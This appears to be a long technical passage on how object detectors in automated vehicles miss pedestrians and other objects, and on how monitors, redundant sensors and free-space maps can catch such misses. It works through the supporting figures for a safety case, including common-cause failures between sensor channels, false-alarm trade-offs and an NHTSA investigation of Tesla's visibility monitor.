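In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) measured these losses inside two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a single-stage detector that classifies a dense grid of boxes directly. For every missed object, they checked whether any candidate box had overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, whether the box still did after adjustment, what class scores that box received, and whether a correct box had existed before duplicate removal.

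The table shows their results for COCO and for ExDark, a set of 7,363 photographs taken in low light.

| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects missed | 29–30% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| *Of the missed objects:* | | | | |
| No candidate on the object | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
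| Wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Correct box removed as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

On COCO, Faster R-CNN formed no usable candidate for a fifth of the objects it missed, or about 6% of all objects. By far the largest group of misses is labelled "background". Miller and colleagues used this label whenever no class scored above 0.3, so it includes pedestrians with a "person" score of 0.28 as well as those with 0.001. A monitor has a fair chance of catching the first kind but almost none of catching the second, and the published shares don't separate them.

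The shares also change with the setting. In images from robots exploring underground, the background group made up 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. In images from a humanoid robot watching a person turn household objects, assigning the wrong class was the main cause, at about 56% and 64% respectively. So a developer can't assume that shares from a public benchmark apply to pedestrians at night. Using a larger feature extractor made little difference to the shares.

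Miller and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN could raise a warning when its first stage gives a region a high objectness score but the detector reports no box there. In every "background" miss, the first stage had proposed a box on the object, but this follows largely from how they define that group. The first stage also proposes 1,000 boxes per image, while a COCO image holds about seven annotated objects, so most proposals must be duplicates or surround something else. The signal may still work, but its usefulness would depend on its false alarm rate.

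These results are dated, because both detectors are from before 2018. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the best average recall documented for COCO (2021) was 0.69, even with 100 boxes allowed per image. It judges this to be at least an order of magnitude short of what a system relying on such a detector alone would need.

The problem remains in later measurements, though they divide the misses differently. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026), which studies a separate network that predicts misses, starts from a detector that found 64.3% of the people in COCO. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) counts the objects for which the EfficientDet detector gave either no box or only one scoring below 0.1. The rate of such misses was highest among distant objects in road, aerial, indoor and everyday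 images. A car that covers 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres covers only about 25 by 18 at 80 metres. Having no score for distant objects is especially bad for a vehicle that needs a long distance to stop.

### Dense detectors and transformers

A different architecture can provide a candidate box for almost every object. On an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet classifies 163,206 boxes, while Faster R-CNN passes only 1,000 proposals to its second stage. As a result, a much smaller share of RetinaNet's misses were objects with no candidate box. But its classifier has to reject far more background, and it also rejected more real objects. Its overall miss rate was slightly higher than Faster R-CNN's on both datasets. Switching from a two-stage to a dense detector may therefore turn objects that were never proposed into objects with very low scores, which helps a monitor only if it can distinguish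 those scores from the ones on empty road.

Transformer detectors, such as DETR and its successors, start from a fixed set of queries, usually several hundred. Each query is a learned list of numbers that the network turns into one box with class scores. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one query, and the network learns to classify the remaining queries as "background".

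Park and colleagues derive what this does to the scores. Let P be the probability that the algorithm pairs a certain query with the object, and let w be the weight of "background" answers in training, for example 0.1. The query minimises its expected loss if its total score for real classes is

P ÷ (P + w(1 − P)).

A query with P = 0.9 should score 0.99, and one with P = 0.001 should score 0.01. One query per object therefore gets a meaningful score, and the spare queries score near zero. In tests on COCO, the spare queries' boxes often still fitted the object well.

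When a detector produces several boxes for each object, a low score on a well-placed box is ambiguous. The score may reflect uncertainty about whether a person is there, or the box may be a duplicate of one that already detects the person. If the main query misses a pedestrian in fog, other queries may still place accurate boxes around the pedestrian, but their scores look like those of the duplicates around every parked car.

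A detector's final stages may retain little information about a missed object for an uncertainty estimate to use. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed images from DETR's successive processing stages and found that objects DETR failed to detect, such as a bicycle, faded from one stage to the next.

The most useful signal Park and colleagues found is the gap between the scores of the boxes a detector keeps and those it rejects. The gap narrows when the network is unsure, and its size correlates strongly with how well the detector performs on the whole image. This is a good argument for examining rejected boxes too. But the gap is measured over the whole image, so ten clearly visible cars could keep it wide while the detector misses the one pedestrian among them.

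### Lowering the threshold

Sometimes the detector does score an object it appears to miss, but discards the result because the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold can then recover the object. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows a street scene in which a detector misses a pedestrian and a car at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.05, it finds both, along with several false boxes.

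If the scores are calibrated, they predict how many false boxes come with each recovered object. Among boxes scored 0.05, one in 20 is correct, so each recovered object comes with an average of 19 false boxes. At 0.01, the average is 99. Better calibration can't improve this ratio because it doesn't separate people from background any better.

Lowering the score threshold recovers more real objects per additional false box where the detector's scores are too low. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein found that YOLOv11 often gave correct boxes on distant objects scores of only 0.3 to 0.6. In the aerial images, a developer could lower the threshold for distant objects from 0.9 to 0.5, and more than 80% of the boxes at a score of 0.5 would still match a real object. Their method, which learns a separate threshold for each distance, recovered up to 95 real objects per additional false box.

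However, boxes with scores below 0.2 rarely matched an object at any distance for either detector tested, so lowering the threshold further adds mostly false boxes. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports about 16,500 false boxes for a drone detector with a threshold of 0.001, on test videos with 28,017 labelled boxes. It treats that setting as a diagnostic because so many false boxes would make any measure of tracking meaningless. Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object for which the detector produced no box.

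A developer could also keep the planner's threshold where it is and send the low-scoring boxes only to the monitor. A false box would then trigger an alarm instead of creating a phantom obstacle for the planner. But at the low thresholds that Taylor and colleagues needed at night, a monitor that reacted to every false box would sound the alarm in practically every frame.

### Asking several networks

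Another reply is to run several networks, or one network several times with dropout, and treat disagreement as a warning. If only one of four networks detects a pedestrian, the disagreement is a reason for the vehicle to drive cautiously. But the networks may all miss the same pedestrian, and then there is no disagreement to act as a warning.

Suppose each of four networks misses 10% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, all four would miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. But if 5% of pedestrians are too faint for any of the networks to detect, all four miss at least 5%, which is 500 times as many. None of the networks outputs a detection for those pedestrians, so their outputs show no disagreement. Dropout probably does worse, because its variants share one set of weights and training images, while an ensemble's networks are trained separately.

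The uncertainty measure in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* makes the problem concrete. For four networks with scores s₁ to s₄, where a network without a box counts as 0, it is

1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) ÷ 4.

If all four networks report the pedestrian with a score of 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.2. If only one does, it is 0.8, which is a clear warning. If none does, the formula would give 1, but it would also give 1 for every patch of empty road.

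The rule for combining the boxes removes even some of the clear warnings. Patel and Jung require three of the four networks to agree on a box, so a pedestrian detected by only one network gets no uncertainty value. They also start from the first network's boxes, so a car that this network misses gets no value even if the other three detect it. Only 39.8% of the annotated cars on nuScenes received an uncertainty value, compared with 85.8% on KITTI. The nuScenes figure is probably unusually low, because it includes cars at any distance and the networks had only about half of the planned training. Still, any threshold on the uncertainty applies only to the cars that received a value.

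A looser rule would keep every box that any network outputs. This would preserve the disagreement between networks but also keep more false boxes. A developer who wants to warn of missed objects should prefer this rule to a vote.

Changing the image instead of the network can also recover some objects. Conde and colleagues ran a detector on mirrored and rescaled copies of each image and combined the boxes. Their measures that count missed objects improved slightly on ordinary images and more on blurred and noisy ones. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* varies the colours around a low threshold and uses the resulting uncertainty to filter out false boxes. In its street scene, the recovered pedestrian and car remain after filtering. Both methods still need the detector to produce a box for a person in at least one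 version of the image.

### What counts as a missed object

The scores can't show how many objects a detector misses, so developers have to count the misses in annotated recordings. The count depends on rules that are easy to overlook. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that determine whether an object counts as found, falsely reported or missed.

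The number of objects counted as missed depends partly on the reference data. A drone filming a junction from above may record a cyclist whom a truck hides from the vehicle. Testers can count the cyclist as missed, or they can exclude hidden road users because the planner should allow for somebody behind a truck. Annotation instructions and test rules also determine which objects are included. The nuScenes tracking test, for instance, leaves out objects without a single LiDAR or radar point, which could exclude the people who are hardest to detect. It also ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on the class.

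Other choices concern how detections are matched to real objects. Suppose a detector reports only the last 4 metres of a 16-metre lorry ahead. The IoU is 0.25 and the box centres are 6 metres apart, so the lorry counts as missed under either an IoU limit of 0.5 or the 2-metre limit in the nuScenes test, even though the detection gives the vehicle behind the exact position of the lorry's rear. If a detector locates a pedestrian correctly but labels them a cyclist, a test that compares classes counts one missed pedestrian and one false cyclist.

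Duration and delay also matter. A miss in one frame out of twenty may not affect driving, and a box that arrives half a second late may be useless even though it looks correct in the recording. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* checks each frame separately and counts any missed car within a region of interest ahead as hazardous, although in its own scenario it takes 14 consecutive misses to cause a crash. That is a cautious choice for a monitor, but it makes the count of hazardous misses a poor guide to the number of crashes.

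A hypothetical example shows how much such rules can change the result. A test set contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 70. Of the other 30, ten are completely hidden behind parked cars, six are more than 50 metres away, four have a predicted box with an IoU of 0.4, and ten are near and visible but have no predicted box.

| Rule | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone | 30 of 100 | 30% |
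| Exclude hidden and distant people | 14 of 84 | 17% |
| Also accept an IoU of 0.4 | 10 of 84 | 12% |

Each of these figures is correct, but an assessor who sees only "12%" can't tell what it counts. A monitor's coverage also depends on the same rules, because its denominator is the number of missed pedestrians. Hoss concludes that no definition of a miss can be entirely objective, because annotators have to use judgement, and that such counts can support a safety argument only if developers state the rules clearly. Even a detector with no misses and no false boxes could cause an accident, for example by getting an object's speed wrong.

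### What box confidence can support

A safety case can use the confidence scores of reported boxes to support a claim about how often those boxes are correct in the tested conditions. Those scores alone are not enough to support claims that the detector misses few objects, that a road without boxes is empty, or that the detector has detected everyone when the monitor raises no alarm.

Developers can claim more for a monitor that also reads rejected candidates, as long as they count the misses it flags. Miller and colleagues' results on COCO indicate the limits. For about 53% of Faster R-CNN's misses, the final list held a box that overlapped the object but was badly placed, had the wrong class or both. Such a box may well have a high score, which would give no warning. The final list held no such box for the other 47%. A monitor that reads every candidate would find a well-placed one for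 80% of all misses, but in most of those cases it would have to recognise people in candidates that the detector had scored as background. The remaining 20% had no well-placed candidate. If pedestrians on the vehicle's roads produced similar shares, no monitor that needs a well-placed candidate for the missed person could support a claim of 90% coverage.

The alarm may still go off when the detector never proposes a pedestrian, because fog that hides the pedestrian may also lower the scores of nearby cars. A developer can count such an alarm as a success if it comes in time. But on an unlit road where the pedestrian is the only object ahead, there are no other boxes whose scores could fall. The safety case should therefore report coverage separately for misses where the detector proposed a candidate box and misses where it did not, and assume zero coverage for the second group unless a test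 has shown otherwise.

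## Evidence about missed objects from outside the detector

A developer who wants safety credit for catching pedestrians the detector missed entirely needs evidence that doesn't depend on a bounding box. It can come from the detector's inner layers, earlier frames, the image itself, a second sensor or a map of free space. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) review the literature on monitors that use such evidence. They warn against firm conclusions about which work best, because researchers evaluate them differently and get conflicting results. Their review cites a comparison in which several methods did poorly although the original papers had reported good results.

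### Networks that predict misses

A detector processes an image in layers, each of which produces grids of numbers called features. A pedestrian can leave a trace in these features even if the detector outputs no box. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) used this to find missed traffic signs. A second network examines places where the detector reported no sign but the features are unusually strong, and predicts whether a sign is there. This locates the miss, but it can't find a sign that left no trace in the features.

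Many newer predictors predict whether the detector missed anything in the frame as a whole. Developers run the finished detector on annotated frames held out of its training, label each frame by whether the detector missed anything, and train a second network to predict that label from the detector's features. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) did this for two camera detectors on two driving datasets and compared the result with a predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores.

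| Detector and dataset | AUROC from scores | AUROC from features | Frames with a miss that the feature-based predictor overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.842 | 19.9% |
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.912 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.716 | 3.1% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.805 | 13.2% |

The features helped a lot on KITTI but very little on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light. The lowest figure in the last column, 3.1%, is for the predictor with the worst AUROC. It overlooked few misses because it raised so many alarms, and its F1 score implies that about three in ten of those alarms were on frames without a miss. For DETR on KITTI, a simpler predictor that used only the last layer had a slightly lower AUROC (0.891) but overlooked just 6% of the frames with a miss. As with confidence scores, the result depends heavily on the threshold.

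*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) sets a task closer to what a safety case requires. It monitors a LiDAR detector and counts only misses in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. An object counts as missed if no box of the right class with a score above 0.1 lies within 3 metres of it. Lowering the score threshold would have recovered few of these misses.

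For each frame, their monitor summarises the features in a few thousand numbers, such as the mean and maximum of each grid. A small network then processes the summaries of four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one.

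The test set had 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so at that setting the monitor would flag about 4,700 of the 6,019 frames. Only 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames, so an alarm would barely raise the estimated chance of a miss. At a setting that caught half of the frames with a miss, the monitor would still flag 24% of the frames without one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supplementary signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

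They also tried using the detector's highest score in each frame, treating a low value as a warning. That did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore higher top scores. Keser and Knoll's score-based predictor did much better, so scores contain some information about misses that a network can learn to use.

Neither frame-level predictor can support a claim about missed pedestrians as it stands. A frame counts as caught even if the alarm was due to a distant parked car and the detector also missed a person in the road. The alarm doesn't locate the missed object, so the vehicle can only respond to the whole scene, for instance by slowing down. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, the features contain no information about that person. The predictor may still learn that foggy frames often contain misses, but its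 alarm would then be a response to the fog rather than to the pedestrian.

The choice of layer also needs testing for each detector. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from the early and middle layers of a LiDAR detector, but Keser and Knoll's network gave almost no weight to the earliest layer of a camera detector. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines on which layers to monitor.

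### Objects that vanish between frames

A pedestrian who was 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still there. A temporal check therefore predicts where each tracked object should appear in the next frame. It raises an alarm if the detector has drawn no box near that position and there is no ordinary explanation, such as the person having gone behind a van.

The check has to tolerate brief gaps. Suppose a detector misses a car ahead in 5% of frames, independently, at ten frames per second. Over an hour behind that car, an alarm triggered by one missed frame would go off about 1,700 times, one triggered by two in a row about 86 times, and one triggered by three in a row about four times. In the stopped-car scenario that Salay and colleagues analysed, 14 missed frames make a crash unavoidable, so waiting for three would leave 11 frames for the vehicle to react. This check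 can therefore be fast enough, and it needs no score for the missing object.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes software that predicts what a robot's perception would output under each suspected fault, such as a damaged sensor or motion blur. The software also uses the robot's control commands, because some faults are easier to tell apart when the robot moves.

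A temporal check can't flag an object that the detector has never found. If the pedestrian in the fog goes undetected from the time they come into range until the collision, there is no track to break off. Developers should therefore measure coverage separately for objects the detector lost and objects it never found, because a high overall figure could come entirely from the lost ones.

### Image quality and unfamiliar input

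An input monitor checks whether the detector can be expected to work on an image, without assessing the objects in it. Simple versions measure brightness, noise or contrast and compare the values with those of the training images. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct images like those in its training set well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The scope checks described earlier, which use statistical distance, work in a similar way on batches of images.

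Ferreira and colleagues judge the simple versions good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light and weather, but poor at detecting a new type of object in an otherwise ordinary scene. Autoencoders are more likely to detect one. However, two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an autoencoder may flag objects that the detector handles easily and fail to flag objects that the detector misses.

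Ferreira and colleagues also stress that unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous and familiar ones aren't always safe. They think input monitoring works if developers have clearly defined the ODD and the detector is reliably free of errors inside it. These are demanding requirements, since many of the misses described in earlier sections happened in ordinary conditions, where an input monitor would correctly classify the image as normal.

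An input monitor could still help protect the pedestrian in the fog, because it can respond to the fog even when there is no sign of a person. But it must first detect the fog, which Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not do reliably.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

A large US investigation concerns this kind of monitor. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, began examining crashes of Tesla vehicles in glare, fog and airborne dust. The drivers were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver.

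NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the regulator had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert about the cameras' performance until immediately before the crash. The summary, which closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the monitor might have affected three of the nine.

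NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in which the monitor did not detect the degraded view or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A temporal check might have flagged a vehicle that FSD lost track of, but not one it never detected. The monitor was meant to cover both cases by detecting poor visibility, but it failed in the same conditions as vehicle detection did.

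These cases show that a monitor in use on public roads can miss fairly common conditions. An assessor should keep that in mind when a developer wants to rely on detecting bad visibility to cover objects the detector never proposes. The cases can't be used to estimate the monitor's coverage, because the regulator started from crashes, so the sample leaves out occasions when the monitor gave a timely warning and nothing happened. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

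The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the regulator asked for much of what an assessor would want to know about any input monitor:

- the numbers of true and false alarms, and of correct and incorrect silences;
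- the alarm thresholds, and the reasons for any changes to them;
- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust;
- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, and from there to the alert;
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its latest document, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests. At that point the case was still an engineering analysis, which is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

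### A second channel

A second sensor with its own software can flag a missed object directly. If the LiDAR channel detects something solid 30 metres ahead and the camera channel detects nothing there, the disagreement triggers the alarm, as in the two-channel train design described earlier. Unlike an input monitor, this check also gives the object's position. It fails when both channels miss the same object.

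Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 100. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that always defeats both channels at once. Let p be the miss rate of each channel and β the share of misses with a common cause. The probability that both miss an object is then approximately

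βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. That is nearly 11 times as often as under independence, although each channel, tested alone, is exactly as good as before.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

By the same numbers, the second channel's coverage as a monitor is 99% of the detector's misses if the channels fail independently. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, coverage falls to 89.2%, just short of the 90% in the specimen claim for the pedestrian monitor. A third channel hardly helps if the same cause makes it miss too, since the probability that all three miss is 0.001 + 0.009³, still about 1 in 1,000. Reducing β is therefore more useful than adding channels.

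Fog is an obvious common cause, because it scatters both the light that reaches a camera and the laser pulses of a LiDAR. It can make joint misses more common even if the channels fail independently within the fog. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 10.5% of pedestrians, and each misses 0.5% in clear weather. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1%. But both miss the same pedestrian in

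0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.105² ≈ 0.00058

of encounters, or about 1 in 1,740, and nearly all of those encounters are in fog. On a foggy road the figure is about 1 in 91. A developer who multiplies the two overall miss rates gets 1 in 10,000 and is wrong about the very conditions in which the second channel matters most.

Tests of driving systems that combine camera and LiDAR data show similar effects. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the systems coped fairly well when each sensor lost a different part of the scene, but safety violations became significantly more frequent when strong light disrupted both sensors together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a case in which fog and an unstable LiDAR scanner together create irregular, moving blind spots. Testing the fault and the fog separately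 might not reveal the blind spots or their effect.

Unusual objects are another common cause of misses. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned truck and of people in winter clothes whom a detector trained in summer doesn't recognise, and conclude that backup sensors don't help with such cases. Their conclusion is convincing if both channels have to recognise the object, since a LiDAR network trained on upright trucks may well miss the overturned one too. But the laser pulses still bounce off the truck, so a channel that only measures whether something solid is in the way has a better chance of detecting it.

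### Evidence of independence

Using different sensors and suppliers gives reason to hope that two channels miss objects independently, but an assessor can ask the developer to check. The developer collects cases in which the camera channel missed a pedestrian and counts how often the other channel missed the same person. With a miss rate of 1% for each channel, 300 such cases would include about three joint misses if the channels were independent, and about 32 if a tenth of the misses had a common cause. Collecting 300 camera misses takes about 30,000 encounters with pedestrians, but 300 are enough to tell these two possibilities apart.

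They are not enough to prove independence. If the developer finds three joint misses, the true share of the camera's misses that the other channel also misses could still be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. Taking the camera's miss rate of 1% as known, the developer can then claim that both channels miss the same pedestrian in at most about 1 case in 3,900.

If annotators worked only from the camera images and LiDAR data, they would not annotate a pedestrian whom neither sensor recorded, so the test would omit the worst joint misses. Staged encounters with dummies avoid this problem.

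An assessor could also ask for:

- separate counts for fog, darkness, glare and unusual objects, since a pooled count can hide a common cause;
- a list of everything the channels share, such as training scenes, annotation rules, mounting position, power supply, clock and software for aligning the sensors;
- tests in which the developer disturbs one shared item at a time and records whether both channels fail;
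- the rate of disagreements in which the second channel was wrong, because each of those is a false alarm.

Shared training scenes are an easily overlooked reason why two networks miss the same object. Even if their sensors differ, both networks can miss a person lying on the road if the vehicle that collected the training data never recorded one.

### From boxes to free space

All these methods look for objects missing from the list of boxes. A developer can instead change the claim from "this box is a pedestrian" to "this space is free." Probabilities then cover every part of the road, including the part where a missed pedestrian is standing, rather than only the detected boxes. The absence of a box is no longer enough for the vehicle to drive into a space; it needs positive evidence that the space is free.

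Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple version for an industrial robot, which compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects, without having to identify the obstacle. They consider it too conservative for a road vehicle to stop for every sensed object, because the right response to a pedestrian differs from the right response to a moving car. A vehicle could still use boxes to choose its response and a free-space check to catch what the boxes omit.

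An occupancy map is the usual way to represent free space. It divides the area around the vehicle into cells and gives each a probability of being occupied. In the classic version, a cell starts at 0.5, meaning that nothing is known, and each sensor reading multiplies its odds:

new odds = old odds × odds from the reading.

Suppose a laser pulse passes through a cell without hitting anything, and that reading alone would imply a 20% chance that the cell is occupied. The odds of occupation from that reading are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. After three such readings, the odds are 0.25³ = 1/64, a probability of about 1.5%. A cell that no pulse has reached stays at 50%. In thick fog, the far end of the road would therefore remain unknown, and the vehicle would have to slow down until it could stop within the space it had confirmed as free.

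The multiplication assumes independent readings. After ten clear ones, the odds are about one in a million. But if a pedestrian's dark coat reflects too little laser light to register, all ten readings are wrong for the same reason, and together they provide hardly more evidence than one. This is the same common-cause problem that affects separate channels, but here it affects successive readings.

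### Calibration of free space

Calibration means the same for free space as for boxes. Of all cells to which the map assigns a 0.99 probability of being free, 99% should be free. A missed pedestrian counts as an error in the map, because the cells under the person's feet have an assigned probability of being free but are occupied. This improves on calibration for boxes, which stays the same however many people the detector misses.

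Good calibration is still not sufficient, though. Suppose a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide is divided into 2,200 half-metre square cells. Every test frame contains one pedestrian, who covers two cells, and the map gives every cell a probability of 0.999 of being free. In each frame, 2,198 cells, or 99.91%, are actually free. The map is calibrated to within a hundredth of a percentage point but contains no information about where the pedestrian is. It has the same defect as a detector that gives every box the same score.

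This could easily happen with a network that learns occupancy from recorded drives. Most road space is empty most of the time, so if fog hides everything, the best-calibrated probability that a cell is empty is the usual share of empty space, close to 1. The vehicle can't distinguish a 0.999 based on observing clear space from a 0.999 based on roads usually being clear. The map should therefore record separately how much of each cell the sensors observed. The intervals between belief and plausibility that Patel and Jung used for offline analysis are one way to express this.

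Calibration for single cells is also weak evidence about the vehicle's whole path. If a path crosses 100 cells, each with a 0.999 probability of being free, the probability that the whole path is free depends on how the cells are related. It is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if the cells are independent, and 99.9% if they are always all free or all occupied together. Real cells are somewhere in between, because one pedestrian covers several neighbouring cells. A developer should therefore take the stretches that the vehicle gave a 0.999 probability of being free before driving into them, and check how many were free.

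A network can also estimate the probability for a whole region directly. If objects were scattered at random with an average density λ(x) at each point x, the probability that region A contains none would be

P(A is empty) = exp(−∫ over A of λ(x) dx).

If the expected number of objects in the vehicle's path is 0.02, the probability that the path is empty is about 98%. The detector that Riedlinger and colleagues proposed in 2025 calculates such probabilities by treating objects as random points whose density it learns from annotated images. Their work shows that a detector can output the probability that an area without boxes is empty, and that developers can test the calibration of that probability. A safety case for unlit roads in fog would still need such a test under those conditions, with reference data that include the people who were hard for the sensors to detect.

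When the map is used as an alarm, the developer can measure its coverage like any other monitor's, by counting the cases where the detector missed a pedestrian but the map's free-space probability fell below the threshold in time. The false-alarm rate includes every stop for a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust, which the sensors may register as occupied space.

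## Whether an alarm lowers the risk

A monitor that catches most dangerous errors prevents harm only if the vehicle then reacts in time. A simple formula combines the two:

rate of harm = encounters per hour × probability of a dangerous error × (1 − c·r),

where c is the monitor's diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous errors it flags) and r is the chance that the reaction to a flagged error prevents harm. Suppose a vehicle meets one pedestrian in its path per hour, and the detector makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 encounters. If every such error leads to harm, that is one harmful event in 1,000 hours. With c = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the rate falls about sevenfold, to one in 6,900 hours.

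| Coverage (c) | Success of the reaction (r) | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.9-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 16.8-fold |

With a coverage of 0.9, no reaction can reduce the risk more than tenfold, because the vehicle gets no warning of the remaining tenth of the errors. A good monitor also achieves little if the vehicle reacts poorly to its alarms. Developers also have to measure r on alarms as they actually occur. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so an alarm 10 metres from a pedestrian may count towards c but will hardly help.

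### False alarms

The formula leaves out any harm that the monitor causes. At ten frames per second, a monitor that raises a false alarm in one frame in 10,000 raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the vehicle brakes hard each time, the car behind may run into it. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out this risk for automatic emergency braking. In the example above, the monitor prevents 0.000855 harmful events an hour, so it does more harm than good if more than about one in 4,200 false alarms leads to an equally serious collision.

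This pressures developers to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a higher threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but lowers coverage from 0.9 to 0.6. The monitor then reduces harm by a factor of 2.3 instead of 6.9. The safety case has to use both the coverage and the false-alarm rate at the threshold set in the released software.

Developers can also filter the alarms, for example by making the system react only when two successive frames trigger one. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would reduce them from 3.6 an hour to one in about 2,800 hours. But a reflection on a wet road can last for many frames. If a tenth of the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, about one every three hours will pass the filter.

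Filtering also takes time. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 20 metres from a pedestrian when the first alarm comes. It must brake within about 0.45 seconds, or four frames, to stop in time. If filtering delays braking by a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

False alarms do less harm if the vehicle reacts to them mildly. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* defines a "cautious state" for a lane-keeping system that receives hazard warnings from outside the vehicle. The state's properties are meant to keep driving safe even if a warning is false. In simulation, the extended system had more time to collision than the ordinary one. An uncertainty monitor could trigger a similar state, so that the vehicle slows gently at first and brakes hard only on stronger evidence.

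Another option is to ignore errors that don't matter to the driving task. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) estimate the risk that a perception failure poses to the vehicle's plan. In their tests, this achieved twice the F1 score of the best existing method, which means a better balance between missed failures and needless alarms.

### Crash rates with a monitor

The probability of a dangerous error is hard to get from tests on single frames, because one missed frame rarely causes a crash. Salay and colleagues designed their safety case template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), to bridge this gap. For each hazardous scenario, it multiplies three probabilities:

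P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern given scenario) × P(crash given both).

In Salay and colleagues' case study, the vehicle approaches a stopped car, and the error pattern is at least 14 missed frames. Developers also have to show that no other pattern could cause the crash, and they have to allow for scenarios they haven't listed. The researchers suggest basing this allowance on an American catalogue that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. That assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers.

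The case study sets the last factor to 1, which assumes that the pattern always ends in a crash. A monitor would lower it to 1 − c·r. With c = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the bound would improve from one crash in about 125 hours to one in about 870. But c here has to be the share of whole sequences that the monitor flags in time, because a monitor might flag many isolated misses and still overlook the long sequences caused by one unusual-looking car.

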